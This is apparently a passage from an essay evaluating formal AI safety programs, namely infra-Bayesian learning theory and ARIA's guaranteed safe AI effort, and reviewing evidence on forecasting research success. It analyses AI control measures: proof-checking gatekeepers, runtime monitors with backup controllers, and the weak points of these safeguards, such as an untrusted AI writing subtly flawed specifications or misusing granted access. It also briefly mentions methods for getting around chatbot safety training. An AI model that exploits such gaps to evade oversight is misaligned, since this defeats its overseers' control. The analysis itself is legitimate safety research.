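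Kosoy proved that regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. With a hundred times as many rounds, total regret is about ten times as large, so the shortfall per round falls to a tenth. The proof makes four assumptions:

- Each hypothesis constrains only the average outcome of an arm.
- The constraints are linear equations, which rules out inequalities.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and can't change too sharply with it.
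- A fixed number of unknown parameters describe all the hypotheses, and they enter the equations linearly.

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data and acts on the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about everything that hypothesis leaves open. If rewards fall short of the guarantee, the algorithm soon rules the hypothesis out. When a clear gap separates hypotheses with different optimal arms, regret grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

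The second assumption is more restrictive than it looks. A hypothesis such as "this arm succeeds between 40% and 90% of the time" is an inequality, and Kosoy reports that simple problems of this kind often have poor regret bounds. Older algorithms for adversarial bandits already do well with few arms, so the new theorems matter mostly when the number of arms is very large or infinite.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, dropped most of these assumptions. They defined a measure of how hard a class of hypotheses is to learn, and showed that it determines whether regret can grow as a power of time with an exponent below one. Their framework also covers reinforcement learning in repeated episodes. For environments with a limited number of states, they obtained a bound that grows as the square root of the number of episodes, while the best earlier bound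 grew as the two-thirds power. But their algorithm may take an impractical amount of computation.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a fast algorithm that achieves the square-root rate in a special case, where the arms and the outcomes each form a ball and the constraints are linear. Kosoy and Pathak's own proof gave the two-thirds power, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it to the square root. Ignoring constants, that lowers the regret bound over a million rounds from about 10,000 to 1,000.

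They also proved that small generalizations make the problem NP-hard, so a fast algorithm is very unlikely to exist. One such generalization replaces the ball of outcomes with the set of probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. This limit is awkward because that is the most natural case. In most of the hard cases, even an agent that already knew the true hypothesis couldn't quickly find its best arm.

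### The first working agents

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with a finite number of outcomes and no memory of earlier states. The agent stores each infinite set of distributions as a short list of its corners, which is enough because the update rule never creates new corners.

Aryal and colleagues first gave the agent a single distribution, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent. They then gave it two arms whose success rates could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. It always chose the second, which guarantees a success rate of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents in the comparison did worse in their worst cases, but each was certain of one extreme pair of success rates. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform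 prior would also choose the second arm. In Newcomb's problem, they gave the agent the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative test was a two-armed bandit with a trap. One arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent didn't know which was which. The world could be safe or risky, and only in a risky world did the 70% arm also carry a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a fixed probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent treated this as Knightian uncertainty.

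| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assuming 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assuming 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assuming 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a well-informed Bayesian agent in the risky setting and did far better than a badly misinformed one. In the safe setting, its median regret was 39.6, about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. Each choice of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so 39.6 corresponds to choosing it 99 times.

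This shows that the mathematics works in code, but it is a weak argument for replacing Bayesian methods. The reported regrets imply that the agent lost about 9.6 on average each time it pulled the trapped arm. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave higher rewards should therefore avoid the trapped arm whenever it thinks a risky world is more than about 4% likely. The misinformed agent failed because it started at 1%, and a slightly more cautious prior might have prevented most of the damage.

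### From bandits to alignment

Infra-Bayesianism is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a program to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and tries to remove its unrealistic features.

Physicalist Superimitation is Kosoy's candidate for an alignment method that could be proved sound within the theory. It is supposed to learn a user's values and act on them. It relies on a version of infra-Bayesianism in which the agent reasons about the physical universe from outside its own point of view. Several steps between the regret bounds and this method are missing.

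The theory needs a way to handle traps, or irreversible mistakes. Suppose one action leads permanently to a good state and another permanently to a bad one, and the agent doesn't know which is which. No learner can guarantee low regret in this case, because it can't undo its first choice. The theory also needs a starting set of hypotheses that is rich enough for the real world but still permits fast computation. The hardness results suggest that this will be difficult to find.

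The agent must also care about things it can't observe directly, such as how many people have malaria, whereas standard reinforcement learning bases rewards only on observations. To learn a user's values, it also needs a theory of which physical systems are agents and what they want. The agenda has proposals for each of these problems but no complete solution. ARIA, which helped fund Kosoy and Pathak, also wants its own tools to represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, so parts of the theory could be used before the rest is finished.

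### Kosoy's case for patience

Like other foundations researchers, Kosoy argues that experimental results on current systems may not carry over to later ones. She also argues that any unexplained aspect of intelligent agency is dangerous. If an AI lacks that aspect, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AI systems. If it has that aspect and nobody understands why, it is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target. The second half of this argument is debatable, since it implies that almost any system people only partly understand is probably misaligned.

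In *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, she proposes that people stop as much other work on AI capabilities as possible and develop the theory until it supports an alignment method with high confidence. They should then run tests that would do little harm if the theory were wrong, return to the theory when a test reveals a problem, and gradually make the tests more ambitious. She says the main way this can fail is that someone else builds a dangerous AI first.

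In her 2023 overview, she was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution but much less sure that it would arrive in time. She wrote that progress had been good for the hours invested, though most of the work remained. The record since then supports both statements. She listed two next steps, extending the bandit results to reinforcement learning and studying how much computation they require, and by October 2026 there were theorems on both. But these are early steps with much work still to do, and the plan depends on a slowdown that its authors can't bring about.

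### Objections and replies

Worst-case reasoning may be too cautious, as the trap experiment illustrates. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret also takes advantage of favorable environments. Suppose an option succeeds 80% of the time. This fits the vague hypothesis that the success rate is between 40% and 90%, but if the agent's list of hypotheses also includes a rate of exactly 80%, the guarantee applies to that hypothesis too. In the long run the agent must earn about 0.8 per round, so caution reduces its reward only where no true hypothesis on the list is more precise. This is a good reply for ordinary bandits, but it is much weaker when there are traps, because the agent can discover that an option is safe only by trying it.

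Few people can read the work. The *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes Watanabe's book on algebraic geometry and statistics, and Kosoy writes in her overview that readers are often confused about why the mathematics matters. She has responded with lectures and mentoring, and considers many of the open problems ready for new researchers to work on in parallel. The bandit thesis and the paper with Appel have passed review at a leading machine learning journal and a leading conference on learning theory, so some outside experts have read them. Aryal and colleagues turned the theory into working code, which is better evidence that others can understand it.

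A third complaint is that the theory doesn't describe neural networks, which are what developers build. Kosoy considers it plausible that deep learning already approximates the kind of learner her theory needs. She gives deep learning theory low priority because many academics already work on it and because breakthroughs there might speed up AI capabilities. In her funding appeal, she says that newer research in the agenda, on how learners exploit the way complex things are built from simpler parts, may explain deep learning or lead to competitive alternatives. Either result would answer the objection, but until one is achieved, researchers can't use a regret bound for a robust bandit to predict what gradient descent will produce.

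### The program's scores

Infra-Bayesianism scores 1 each for empirical contact, modest scope and closeness to real training. The three-year window starts with Kosoy's 2024 thesis, which gave a concrete algorithm and a regret bound for it.

The score for contact rests on Aryal and colleagues' experiments, which illustrate the theory on toy problems but don't test a prediction about a trained network. Modest scope gets a 1 because the agenda is very large, but people can work on robust bandits or use the update rule without accepting the rest. The worst-case decision rule is useful by itself, but it predates the program, so its popularity elsewhere doesn't count. Closeness gets a 1 because the theorems describe agents that learn from data, but by methods very unlike gradient descent.

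Starting the window in 2020, when Kosoy and Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, would lower the score for contact to 0 and mean that the five years needed to count as a survivor have already passed. Aryal and colleagues, who work outside CORAL, built agents with the theory in 2026, so a generous judge could already call it a narrow survivor, like cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. But one workshop paper about two-armed bandits and Newcomb's problem is very weak evidence of use, and a second group building on it would make the case much stronger.

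## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs about what a system will do

Kosoy's regret bounds limit how much an agent loses while it learns, but they still allow mistakes. Before switching on a controller, a power grid operator wants to know that it won't cause a blackout. Researchers in guaranteed safe AI are trying to provide that kind of assurance.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues described three components of guaranteed safe AI in a 2024 paper. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that the system will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model allows, or that the probability of a violation stays below some limit.

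The world model is the unusual part of guaranteed safe AI. Engineers can already prove facts about a program's inputs and outputs, such as that small changes to a picture won't change the label an image classifier gives it. But these proofs don't cover what happens outside the program, where people get hurt. David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, argued in his 2024 thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI program that nobody can define physical safety without a model of the place where the system will operate.

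### A controller for a power grid

Britain's grid runs at a frequency of about 50 hertz. The frequency falls when people use more power than the generators supply, and rises when they use less. Suppose an AI system steadies it by charging and discharging batteries. A very simple version of the three components could look like this:

- World model: if x is the difference from 50 hertz, then one second later the difference is x − u + w. The controller chooses the correction u. The disturbance w, which comes from people and generators switching on and off, can be anything from −0.04 to 0.04.
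- Safety specification: if x starts between −0.2 and 0.2, it must never leave the range from −0.5 to 0.5.
- Verifier: a program that accepts a proof of this claim only if every step is valid.

Simulation can't settle the question, because even if the disturbance could take only two values, a single day would have 2⁸⁶⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences. A certificate avoids this problem by reducing a claim about all possible histories to a claim about one step.

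The proof needed here uses a barrier certificate, a function B that is zero or negative in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state, and that no single step can raise from zero or below to above zero. The system therefore cannot reach an unsafe state, however long it runs.

If the controller always corrects a fifth of the deviation, so that u = 0.2x, then B(x) = |x| − 0.2 is a barrier certificate. When the deviation is at most 0.2, the next one is at most 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.2. The frequency therefore stays between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz forever, well within the specification.

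The same certificate works for a neural network if the network's correction is always within 0.16 of x. The verifier can confirm this by dividing the range from −0.2 to 0.2 into short intervals and calculating limits on the network's output in each. This check doesn't require knowing how training produced the network or how it works inside.

Engineers use a Lyapunov function to prove that a system settles at its target. The function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. Without disturbances, x² is a Lyapunov function for the simple controller, because it shrinks by 36% each second.

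A third kind, the supermartingale certificate, limits the probability that a system ever reaches an unsafe state. It gives each state a value that is never negative, doesn't rise on average as the system runs, and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. The probability is then no higher than the value of the starting state. By the same reasoning, a gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching £10,000.

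### Finding a certificate and checking it

Checking the grid certificate took one line of arithmetic. Finding one for a real grid, with thousands of interacting variables, means searching an enormous space of functions without a general method. Ammann suggests training a second neural network to serve as the certificate. If the checker finds a state where the certificate fails, that state becomes a new training example. Even an untrusted AI system can do the search, because a small, well-understood program checks the result.

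Checking takes less computation than finding, but it can still take a lot. If a system has ten variables and the verifier divides each one into 100 intervals, the verifier has 10²⁰ boxes to examine. Better methods examine far fewer, though the difficulty still grows quickly with the size of the system.

A valid certificate also depends on the world model. In August 2019, after a lightning strike, two large generators stopped supplying Britain's grid at almost the same time. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz and about a million customers lost power. The simple model would not have allowed for a disturbance that large, so the blackout would have happened despite a correct proof. A better model would include such failures, but someone has to think of them and decide how many to allow for at once.

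### Deployment through a gatekeeper

Dalrymple's plan for ARIA was to have a gatekeeper let a powerful AI system operate only if a verifier had accepted a proof that the system met the specification. AI systems would help write the world models and specifications, and people would audit them. One frontier model would be adapted to search for proofs, and another would be trained with a form of reinforcement learning that made it easier to verify.

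A gatekeeper can also work while the system runs. Before each action, it checks that a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety afterward. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over immediately. This is safe within the model because the previous check showed that the backup could recover from the current state. The method works even if the AI is too complicated to verify as a whole, as long as the backup is simple enough to verify.

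Dalrymple also hoped that gatekeepers would change how countries and companies develop AI. He used a simple game-theoretic model to consider when rivals would agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees. In his most ambitious scenario, this restricted AI would have to make the world safe from rogue systems in less than 15 years and, until then, provide more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. Under those conditions, no participant would gain by breaking the agreement alone.

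### ARIA's change of course

ARIA planned to fund the program for four years. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) mentions electricity as a possible use, because balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3 and even small improvements could save a lot. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine British teams were working on the applications part of the program by April 2025.

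ARIA made the first major change in November 2025, when it moved the £18 million to mathematical tools. It had planned to give the money to a single nonprofit to adapt frontier models for the gatekeeper, and had offered to pay up to five teams for three and a half months to develop full proposals. It canceled the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the nonprofit was supposed to develop, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant.

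ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of cyber-physical applications, in which software would control physical equipment. It said AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". That hypothesis mattered because a gatekeeper protects the public only if people can't get the same dangerous abilities from an ordinary chatbot.

Nora Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple, who became an adviser. She wrote in her May 2026 thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

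There is a good mathematical reason to start with "pure cyber" attacks, which ARIA's call for proposals describes as working by sending bits through wires. If researchers can specify everything the software may do and prove that it does nothing else, such an attacker has nothing to exploit. The world model needed for this proof describes a computer, which people designed, rather than a hospital or a city.

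In the call, ARIA asked teams to work in eight-week cycles. Teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, then an independent red team spends a week trying to break it. In the last week, the teams review the results and choose the next target. ARIA eventually funded eight projects with £22 million. The first cycle was due to end in late October 2026, so the most important results are only starting to arrive.

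### How much people can now verify

Proofs about software used to require an enormous amount of work. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. From 2012 to 2017, the American defense research agency DARPA ran a program that built verified flight-control software for vehicles including a helicopter. Ammann's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) recounts that expert attackers could not break it.

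General-purpose AI has greatly reduced the work of formal verification. On a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, existing models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. A year later, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the length of the proofs at about 180 million lines.

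OpenNET's *Anthropic Develops a Technique for Formally Verifying Existing Software with AI* (2026, in Russian) gives more detail. The libraries already had fuzzing tests, which feed a program many strange inputs to see if it crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications and proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

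These proofs cover code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor much less common than x86. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what Leip believes is the first published machine-checked proof about the complete run of an ordinary 64-bit x86 Linux program. The proof covers one program, but the method is meant to be reusable.

All this supports Dalrymple's decision not to spend £18 million on specialized models, since a general-purpose one did the proving.

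Verification of neural networks has not advanced nearly as far. Researchers compare their tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, whose 2022 problems included an image classifier with 138 million weights. The usual task is to prove that small changes to an image don't change its label. Proofs about a whole transformer have covered much smaller networks, such as those Gross and colleagues trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. The largest language models are far bigger than any of these, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer that a verifier could use. The big results of 2026 are therefore proofs *by* an AI model about ordinary software, and they don't establish anything about what the model itself will do.

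### What a proof leaves out

Many people doubt that anyone can write a faithful world model of human beings, diseases or economies. Dalrymple partly conceded this in 2024, when he restricted early applications to fields that scientists already understand well and where small measurement errors don't ruin predictions. He also argued that a model has to cover only what matters for the task, and can leave some quantities uncertain. The grid model, for example, puts bounds on the combined effect of people turning on their kettles without predicting when they will do so.

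This answer works well for grids but poorly for conversation. Suppose a specification forbids a chatbot from saying anything that leads a reader to do harm. If the world model allows for every reaction a reader might have, almost no sentence is provably safe. A narrower range of reactions would permit useful answers, but choosing that range would involve guesswork. Ammann suggests that in fields like epidemiology, researchers may have to verify consistency instead of correctness. They could then prove that the parts of an epidemic model agree with one another, but not that the disease behaves as the model predicts.

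Specifications can also miss what matters. The 2024 thesis gives an example that requires the AI to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A controller that could easily prevent a blackout but doesn't would satisfy this requirement, because the same people would have lost power if it had done nothing. And if the limit applies separately to each day, the chance of at least one such harm in a year could be as high as 3.6%.

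Even for simple software, a proof can hold without showing that the program does its job. Ammann's letter describes a verified version of the compression library zlib, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would meet the same specification without compressing anything. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the right specifications and models becomes the bottleneck. Their firm sells verification and stands to benefit from this claim, but the zlib example suggests they are right.

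ARIA responds by funding tools that help people write specifications and discover their consequences, along with research on how the people affected should help choose them. The red team can also look for attacks that the specification's writers forgot. This should work well for firewalls, where a successful attack is easy to recognize. It would be much harder to notice that a specification for an AI adviser had left out something people value.

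Finally, a proof doesn't constrain the physical world. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says that formal evidence is good only if the verified model matches the system that engineers built. Verifying compiled code keeps compiler bugs from undermining the proof, and ARIA wants to extend proofs down to the hardware. But these proofs would address only pure cyber attacks, which exclude bribery, phishing, misconfigured systems, and devices that leak secrets through their power use. In its call, ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for only 30% to 40% of the cost of all cyberattacks.

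For physical systems, both versions of ARIA's plan include monitors that compare incoming data with the world model and raise an alarm when the two disagree. The alarm could catch a wrong assumption before it causes harm, but it hands control to a backup whose own proof relies on the same model. If the grid has just lost more generators than the model allows, nobody has proved that the backup can cope either.

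### Did the program improve or give up?

On the favorable reading, ARIA's program acquired the traits of past survivors. It replaced a plan that needed new mathematics, new AI systems and international agreement with components that are each useful on their own. Attackers test the work every eight weeks, and the software has obvious users. The program could also contribute directly to AI safety. ARIA says the eight projects include work on containing AI agents, and a verified barrier around an agent limits the damage the agent can do, whatever its goals.

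Some of the original ambition remains. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists work on certificates at Oxford and Birmingham as active, although Kosoy's project has closed.

On an unfavorable reading, ARIA kept the proofs and gave up the alignment goal. Dalrymple set out in 2024 to refute three claims: that nobody can formally specify real-world safety, that AI trained to satisfy such a specification would not be competitive, and that nobody would use it even if it were. The money for testing the second claim went to tools, and ARIA canceled the phase meant to test the third on physical systems. Neither the second nor the third has been refuted. A verified firewall can stop an AI from breaking in, but not from misusing access its owner gave it.

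One of Ammann's open questions is whether the program should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, because its usefulness depends partly on how aligned and reliable those models are. In 2024 the gatekeeper was supposed to provide safety even if the AI behind it was not trustworthy. A proof checker still protects against false proofs, but not against an AI that writes a subtly bad specification or misbehaves in some other part of its work.

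The unfavorable reading is more accurate about alignment, though the change was probably a good use of public money. ARIA responded sensibly to faster AI progress, and more secure software is valuable when AI systems can find so many bugs. But the program became easier to test mainly because it changed its subject. Software verification was already successful before anyone proposed guaranteed safe AI, so a verified firewall in 2027 would be weak evidence for the 2024 idea. The evidence would be strong if a learned controller ran part of a real grid under a verified limit on risk and outperformed the existing system.

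### The program's scores

The two versions need separate scores. Both fall within three years of the 2024 paper.

| Version | Empirical contact | Modest scope | Closeness to real training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: AI deployed through gatekeepers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2026: AI-written proofs, starting with cybersecurity | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The 2024 version scores 1 for empirical contact because researchers had demonstrated certificates on small control problems, but nobody had tried the whole workflow. The workflow's parts were separable, and Dalrymple thought success with any of them would be valuable, but the safety case depended on all of them working together. The 2024 version scores 2 for closeness because the certificates apply to neural controllers trained by methods similar to ordinary reinforcement learning, though the networks are small.

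The main prediction of the 2026 version is that trained AI models can write proofs good enough to secure real software. This prediction could have failed, and people outside ARIA have tested it on a large scale through their work on 123 libraries. The program scores 2 rather than 3 for contact because there is much less evidence on whether the resulting software withstands determined attackers. It scores 3 for scope because a verified library protects its users even if the rest of the program fails.

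Closeness falls to 0 because the programs being verified were never trained. Someone who gave more weight to the remaining research on neural certificates could score it 1 or 2. The low score may not hurt adoption, because a proof about compiled code applies directly to the code that runs. It matters more for whether adoption would count as success in AI safety. If banks and power companies use the verified components but AI developers don't, the 2026 version could meet its own goals and still not hold up as a formal program for AI safety. It would meet that standard if outsiders relied on its proofs to contain AI agents or secure the computers that train them.

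## How well research success can be forecast

The five programs' scores are useful only if outsiders can predict which research will succeed. Researchers in several fields have measured how well people make such predictions, mostly about work much smaller in scale than a program.

### Single findings

The easiest outcome to forecast is whether a published result will replicate, meaning that another team gets the same result with new data. The answer is usually clear within months. In a prediction market on replication, researchers trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if the replication succeeds, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a 70% chance of success.

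In 2021, Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four forecasting projects covering 103 findings in the social and behavioral sciences, about half of which replicated. Prediction market prices were on the right side of 50% for 73% of the findings, and a survey of experts did almost as well. The original p-value, a measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, also helped predict replication. It is encouraging for the use of survival traits that something any outsider can look up had some predictive value.

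The largest test is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). According to The New York Times (2026), a DARPA official wondered whether AI could predict a study's trustworthiness, which would first require far more data on replication. SCORE involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). For the replication part, Tyner and colleagues' *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers, and 151 of the claims (55%) replicated. Counted by paper, the rate was 49%. *Across the social sciences, half of research doesn't replicate* (Science, 2026) reported that there is "no reliable way to tell in advance which ones will falter".

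A forecaster who is right 73% of the time has some skill, but is still wrong about more than one finding in four. Small tests can make a method look better than it is. In 2023, Hannah Fraser and colleagues reported 84% accuracy for a structured group discussion, but their validation study covered at most a few dozen claims.

The rate also depends heavily on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions of replication and got estimates ranging from 29% to 75%. "Held up" is a vaguer standard than any of these, so a forecast about formal programs will probably shift at least as much when the definition changes.

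Predicting the result of a new experiment is harder, because there is no published result to start from. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard online workers would work at a dull typing task under 15 different incentives. The average of their forecasts was quite accurate and beat 96% of the individual experts. Professors with more citations or higher rank did no better than the others.

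In AI research, individual judgment looks worse. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) took pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting around a chatbot's safety training, and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Human experts in natural language processing (NLP) were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A language model trained on thousands of earlier pairs reached 64.4% on the same questions. The experts did this poorly even though the questions were narrow, the answers already existed, and they worked in the field.

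### Papers and grants

Reviewers of finished papers have more evidence than people forecasting the success of research, but they still often disagree. In 2014, the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on 26% of them. Each committee rejected more than three quarters of its papers, so they could agree on many rejections by chance. Two committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected more than half.

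The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the organizers had run the process again.

Consistency is not the same as foresight, so Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had run the 2014 experiment, went back seven years later to see how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among accepted papers, review scores had no correlation with citations. Among rejected papers that eventually appeared elsewhere, they did. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. (Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but they do measure something about use.)

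Two analyses of much the same data on grants from the US National Institutes of Health appear to reach opposite conclusions about how well reviewers predict a project's success. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Even after adjusting for the applicant's record and institution, they found that a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20% and found that the scores were poor at distinguishing productive grants from unproductive ones.

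Both can be right. Li and Agha measured an average tendency, and with so many grants even a weak tendency is easy to detect. Fang and colleagues asked whether scores help funders choose between particular applications, where the variation from one grant to the next is much larger than the tendency. They also looked only at the top of the score range, because funders often have to decide there, and restricting the range weakens any correlation. If scores and later output both followed bell curves and had a correlation of 0.3 across all applications, the correlation among the top 20% by score would be about 0.15. Neither analysis includes unfunded applications, so neither can show what the rejected projects would have produced.

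The same problem affects alignment funding. UK AISI's reviewers could probably recognize many weak applications when they drew up their shortlist, but choosing which shortlisted projects to fund was harder, and their assessments were probably less informative at that stage.

### Ideas before anyone has tried them

Chenglei Si and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a promising idea leads to good research. In their first study, more than 100 NLP researchers wrote ideas or reviewed them blind. The reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than the experts'.

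In a second study, published in 2025, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from one of the two sources to carry out. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The model's earlier advantage disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

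Reviewers of a plan have to imagine the experiment going well, while reviewers of the finished paper can see if the comparison was unfair or the effect tiny. The sample is small, and some of the difference between projects must come from the people who did the work, but random assignment makes that unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups. Plans can look good for reasons that have little to do with whether they will work, which supports giving formal programs no credit for planned experiments.

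### Proposals for alignment research

The best measurements for alignment so far measure whether experts agree with each other. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 proposals for experimental projects, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers judged each proposal. They had about six minutes to score it alone from 1 to 5 and about four to discuss it in pairs, and then they revised their scores.

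Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals they preferred 53% of the time, about as often as chance. When a researcher was highly confident in a judgment after discussion, researchers outside that discussion agreed with it 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They estimate that other researchers match these answers 77% of the time, but this figure covers only relatively clear comparisons because the doubtful ones were removed.

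Recordings of the discussions suggest why people disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. In 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. Discussion can clear up a misreading in minutes, but it can't settle whether a technique generalizes, which requires an experiment.

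The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the expert labels 60% of the time, and the others were close to chance. The models erred partly because they put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared one. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues note that the models are difficult to rank, because with only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

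Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks and measured how efficiently they designed experiments and learned from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead, though he mentions serious criticisms of the benchmark and a possible leak. Models therefore seem better at designing experiments than at choosing projects as experts would, but the comparison is imperfect because *TasteVal* scores results and *TASTE* scores agreement with experts.

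Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models read the literature up to 2025 and propose projects, then compared the proposals with what each field published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches.

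A more basic limit of *TASTE* as a guide to forecasting is that nobody carried out the proposals. A model that scored 100% would have learned to predict which proposals a confident safety researcher prefers. Given the results of Wen and Si, it would be rash to assume that those proposals are the ones that work.

### Whole programs

There is even less data on whole research programs. A program can take decades to succeed or fail, so an experienced funder still sees few outcomes. Programs also change their goals, as ARIA's did between 2024 and 2026, which makes it unclear which forecast to check. And no one can rerun a program under the same conditions.

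Philosophers of science have argued about the problem mostly from historical cases. Imre Lakatos held that scientists work in research programs, each with a hard core of assumptions that its members protect by adjusting less central ones. A program is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures.

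One of his examples is the chemist William Prout's 1815 proposal that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an obvious counterexample, and the program looked hopeless for much of the nineteenth century. Then physicists discovered isotopes. Natural chlorine is about three quarters atoms of weight 35 and one quarter atoms of weight 37, which averages 35.5. A sensible funder in 1880 would have rejected Prout's idea, which would have been an important mistake.

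Lakatos concluded that people can judge a program only with hindsight, and that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating one as long as they are honest about its record. Paul Feyerabend replied that this standard rules nothing out unless someone adds a time limit, because if it is reasonable to wait for a program to recover, it is always reasonable to wait a little longer. Lakatos answered that journals could still refuse to publish work from degenerating programs and foundations could refuse to fund it.

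Feyerabend has the stronger argument here. Refusing to fund a program because of its poor record makes sense only if that record is evidence that the program will keep doing poorly, and Lakatos's theory gives no reason to believe it is. To justify refusing, a funder needs an argument that past cases are a guide to future ones.

Richard Dawid's *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) tries to explain why many physicists trust string theory, an attempt to describe all particles and forces at once, even though nobody has been able to test it directly. Physicists have searched hard for alternatives without finding any, and the theory turned out to explain things it wasn't designed to explain. Dawid argues that these facts support the theory mainly because earlier theories in particle physics had the same features and later passed their tests. The standard example is the Higgs boson,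 which theorists proposed in 1964 and experimenters found in 2012.

The argument from survival traits is that a new theory is more likely to succeed if it has a feature that past successes had.

### Testing Dawid's argument

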